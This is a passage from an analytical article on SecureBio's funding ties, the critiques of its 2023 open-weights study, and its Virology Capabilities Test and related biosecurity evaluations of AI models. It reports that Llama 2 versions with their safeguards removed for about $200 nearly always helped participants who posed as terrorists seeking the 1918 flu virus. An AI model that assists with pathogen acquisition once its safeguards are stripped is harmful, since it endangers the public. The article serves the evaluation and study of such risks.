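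Even evaluators that get access can face restrictive terms. Kaufman's impression is that companies often allow only a short time for testing, or leave the safeguards on, so evaluators can't measure the model's underlying knowledge. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. OpenAI was more generous in other respects, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it also provided a version that hadn't learned to refuse requests. Such access makes the results more useful, but it also means SecureBio would lose more if a company withdrew it.

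METR (2026), a nonprofit that also evaluates AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's principles allow a developer much less control than that.

Kaufman would like governments to require companies to give evaluators access. Official rules could then set out which payments and gifts are acceptable. He expects they would allow a grant like this one, but a regulator could just as well adopt something like Apollo's rule.

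### Could SecureBio do without AI money?

Kaufman estimates that refusing money linked to OpenAI would have delayed Detection's work by about six months. He says that refusing all money linked to AI companies would have made fundraising extremely hard, and that Detection would probably have had to shrink a great deal or do work it thought less valuable in order to please other funders. These are a grant recipient's own estimates, but they suggest that SecureBio could have turned down OpenAI's money only by relying more on other donors with ties to the industry.

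He would probably count Coefficient Giving among them. He doesn't say why, but the most likely reason is that its main donors invested in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz took part in the company's first large funding round, which Tallinn led in 2021 and which raised $124 million. Anthropic didn't publish the size of his share. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

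These ties are looser than the OpenAI Foundation's, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Asana, while the foundation's endowment consists of its stake in OpenAI. But two of SecureBio's most important philanthropic backers, Moskovitz and Tallinn, have still had a financial interest in a company whose models SecureBio tests.

Coefficient Giving may also be less willing to pay for Detection than it was. In its 2026 call for proposals, it listed metagenomic detection among areas outside its current priorities, which it might still fund but where applications were less likely to succeed.

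Other funders also support work on AI and biology. The Hewlett Foundation, whose wealth comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, has given $3.4 million to researchers at the University of Virginia, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. They will study how well AI models' test scores predict what the models can do in a real laboratory, which is close to the AI division's work. Detection would need about five grants of that size to match one year of the OpenAI Foundation's money.

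## How have ties to effective altruism affected the reception of SecureBio's AI risk work?

SecureBio's ties to effective altruism have made some people distrust its work on AI, but AI companies and governments still use it. The most detailed criticism came in 2023, after researchers at MIT and SecureBio published a paper warning against the open release of powerful AI models. Critics objected that the experiment lacked a basic comparison and that Open Philanthropy had paid for it. SecureBio's later tests are much better designed, though nobody yet knows how well they predict real danger.

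### What exactly is the suspicion?

The suspicion is that a funder already worried about AI-assisted pandemics pays for studies of that danger, the studies find it, and advocates then cite them in support of restrictions the funder favours. This combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Open Philanthropy chooses researchers who already share its worries. Its grant lists and the researchers' earlier writing could show this.
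- The money changes what researchers find. To show this, critics would need something like a conclusion that changed after a funder commented on it, or a pattern of funded teams getting more alarming results than other teams on the same question.
- Shared funding makes studies that agree look more independent than they are. Anyone can check this by tracing who paid for each study and who cites whom.

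The claim about choosing researchers is almost certainly true of SecureBio, which exists to prevent catastrophic pandemics. A funder who thought such pandemics unlikely would have little reason to support it. Funding people who share one's concerns is normal in philanthropy, but it can mislead the public even if every researcher is honest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, reminds AI developers that the tobacco industry selectively funded scientists who favoured its side. Two of the paper's co-authors work at SecureBio. The warning is about companies, but a philanthropist with strong views could distort a field in the same way.

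### The 2023 paper on open models

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, lets anyone run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) examined how this could affect pandemic risk. Kevin Esvelt and Ben Mueller were among the co-authors, and Open Philanthropy funded the work.

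The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. One version had Meta's safeguards, and the other came from developers who had removed them for about $200.

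The safeguarded version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant got all the information they would have needed, though one came very close. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe and required to carry insurance.

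The study had no group that used only the internet, so it could show that a model without safeguards answers more readily, but not that it helps anyone more than a search engine would. The study was also small, with 17 participants, and only 11 of them followed the instruction to ask nothing but openly malicious questions.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection about search engines. They replied that people use chatbots for things they could look up because chatbots are easier, and that future models would be better still. Both points are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure either.

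### "Propaganda or Science"

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, was the most thorough attack. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. For each source, 1a3orn asked whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped them from making weapons.

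1a3orn's search repeatedly led to an earlier experiment, two of whose authors worked at SecureBio. In it, students without scientific training had questioned chatbots about pandemics, again with no comparison group. 1a3orn found that the paper by Gopal and colleagues also lacked a comparison group, and complained about how they had revised it. They had trained the altered model further on virology papers. After critics objected, they added that this had made no appreciable difference, but described no experiment to support the claim.

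1a3orn then noted that Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Center for AI Safety, which had also cited the student experiment. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might sincerely have wanted an answer but funded experiments that couldn't provide one, or that it might have wanted scientific-looking footnotes for a ban it already supported. 1a3orn thought the truth could be somewhere in between.

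This map is good evidence that shared funding made support for the case look more independent than it was. A reader who saw several organisations raise the same alarm could easily have missed that they relied on one weak experiment and shared a funder. But we can't tell from the map which explanation is right, because it would look the same in both cases.

Several replies to *Propaganda or Science* disputed what it said about motives. An employee of another organisation that Open Philanthropy funds recalled only one project in a year and a half that the funder had suggested. The same person noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written the paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to biological weapons. Others objected that the Centre for the Governance of AI hadn't called for a ban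 on existing open models, and that Gopal and colleagues had proposed liability and insurance.

The criticism of the method was much better founded. A co-author agreed that, without a search comparison, the paper didn't show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism, but stood by the warning about future models.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, wanted the study repeated with a control group. The employee added that biosecurity researchers keep some evidence private because publishing it could help an attacker. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants laws passed because of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. I think this is right, because people who can't check the evidence have to decide whether to trust the researchers, so it matters more who pays them.

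The study's missing comparison would have been just as serious a flaw if a government had paid for it. The funding mainly affected how willing readers were to give the study the benefit of the doubt. Some of those readers were effective altruists. In a discussion on the movement's forum titled *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one commenter said the most important charge for that audience was that Open Philanthropy was funding low-quality science.

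### Did the press criticise SecureBio?

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article feared that talk of future catastrophes would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Some also thought that licensing advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine replied that such rules would burden the biggest companies most, and that neither the funder nor its grantees were acting for financial gain.

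One critic called the influence "all kind of hidden", which is a little unfair because Open Philanthropy had advertised its *Technology Policy Fellowship* on its own website. But a lawmaker advised by a fellow may still not know who pays the fellow's salary.

Politico followed up in late 2023 with *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which an anonymous biosecurity researcher called effective altruism's presence in Washington "an epic infiltration".

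Neither article names SecureBio. The nearest thing to direct criticism came from Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who attacked a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers who had suggested that chatbots could greatly speed up bioweapons development. Raji said anyone could find the same material on Google. Politico didn't identify the study. Her description fits the student experiment but could also fit other work.

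Two biosecurity researchers told Politico that they had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly raise biological risks. They asked for anonymity because groups linked to effective altruism fund their organisations, and they feared retaliation. The article does not mention any funder threatening them. Still, if sceptics keep quiet to protect their grants, experts will seem to agree more than they do.

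In the same article, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, made the most direct claim that money changed research. She had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy also funds, and said her superiors there had pressed researchers to present issues as potentially catastrophic to win more grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats began long before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016. Even if Connell is right, her claim is about how an organisation other than SecureBio chose and framed its topics.

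Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, argued that data on catastrophes is limited because they haven't happened yet, and that people had dismissed the funder's pandemic work as speculative before COVID-19. This is a fair defence of studying the risk, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a control group, since a study can include one without any catastrophe having occurred.

By 2024, leaders of the House AI Task Force shared these doubts. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) reports that Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, said fear of advanced models wasn't enough for him to support legislation, and that he would need to know what the threat was. He wasn't talking about SecureBio, but a good test of what models can do would at least help show what the threat is.

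### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked them, aiming for questions that a web search couldn't easily answer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialties.

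Models have improved since then. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks dangerous capabilities, lists a score of 48% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In 2026, an unreleased version of an OpenAI model scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. Companies have since released stronger models, so the record is probably higher now.

The VCT avoids the worst problem of the 2023 experiments because it could have produced a reassuring result. If the models had scored far below the virologists, that would have been evidence that AI wasn't yet much help with this kind of work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* dates the first model to beat the median expert to February 2024, so the models critics and researchers were arguing about in 2023 hadn't reached that level.

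The test has its own weaknesses. Each correct answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and specialists average only 22%, so some of their "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements about how to fix an experiment. The VCT also compares AI models with experts working without them, so it doesn't show whether a beginner does better with AI than with a search engine, which critics of the 2023 papers most wanted to know.

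Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. At the time, the VCT was an exception.

Some sources also still appear more independent than they are. The Center for AI Safety has received Open Philanthropy money too, including a $5.2 million grant in 2022. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, likewise found that o3 scored about twice as well as expert virologists. But Lennart Justen co-wrote the 2023 paper on open models, and he used questions from the VCT itself. He ran each test ten times, so his study is useful evidence that the scores are repeatable, but it doesn't show whether the questions are good. His results on tests built by other groups, where several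 models also matched or beat experts, are better evidence on that point.

### Who relies on SecureBio's tests?

Five leading AI companies, the US government and the EU use SecureBio's work. The Center for AI Safety says xAI added safeguards to its models because of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic has written that the major companies share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, which is why TakeOverBench chose to track it.

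Mueller and Donoughe write that the test also came up throughout a House hearing on AI and biology in December 2025. In her written testimony for the hearing, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), the physician Jassi Pannu cited the test and told the subcommittee that some models now outperform expert virologists. She also cited ABC-Bench, SecureBio's test of AI agents, in which the best models beat most human experts on tasks such as controlling laboratory robots.

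Pannu also described a test from another group in which AI agents were still far from replacing a human bioinformatician, so her account wasn't one-sided. However, she works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so the subcommittee was hearing SecureBio's work cited by someone whose employer is also an Open Philanthropy grantee.

The use of SecureBio's tests shows that people trust the organization, but it doesn't prove that the tests are valid. AI companies need some way to measure biological risk, and a shared test lets them compare models even if nobody has established what a given score means. Governments may then choose the same test because the companies already use it. To validate the VCT, researchers would have to compare models' scores with what people can achieve with those models' help.

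SecureBio doesn't claim to have shown how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk. Mueller and Donoughe call the link "an open question" and made it a priority for 2026. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the plan for an international group that SecureBio advises, goes further, stating that no current type of evaluation directly measures biological risk and that high scores may mean little if the real obstacle is materials, hands-on skill or laboratory space. This is very close to one of 1a3orn's main points in 2023.

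*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an analysis from the AI safety community, estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The estimate depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists, which no AI benchmark can measure.

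Some biologists also doubt how capable AI is in their field. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, as saying in June 2026 that she wasn't seeing chatbots come up with brand-new ideas. She wasn't talking about SecureBio, and her point doesn't conflict with the VCT results, because the VCT measures troubleshooting. Someone could also do great harm with existing methods.

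### Do high scores mean real help?

The early evidence is mixed. In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The researchers estimated that those with AI did about 1.4 times as well, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results were compatible with no benefit or a much larger one.

A University of Virginia study funded by the Hewlett Foundation, not Open Philanthropy, should help. According to the UVA School of Data Science, the researchers plan to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields and randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or only a web search. Signature Science, the Texas contractor, will score the protocols and try to carry them out without knowing which group wrote them. All experiments will use harmless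 organisms and standard cell lines.

This design includes the search-only group that the 2023 studies lacked. If the students with AI write much better protocols, it will be harder to argue that chatbots only repeat what people can find on Google. If they don't, high benchmark scores will look less alarming, at least for users like these. But the students won't carry out the protocols, so the study can't show whether AI gives beginners the practical skill to do so.
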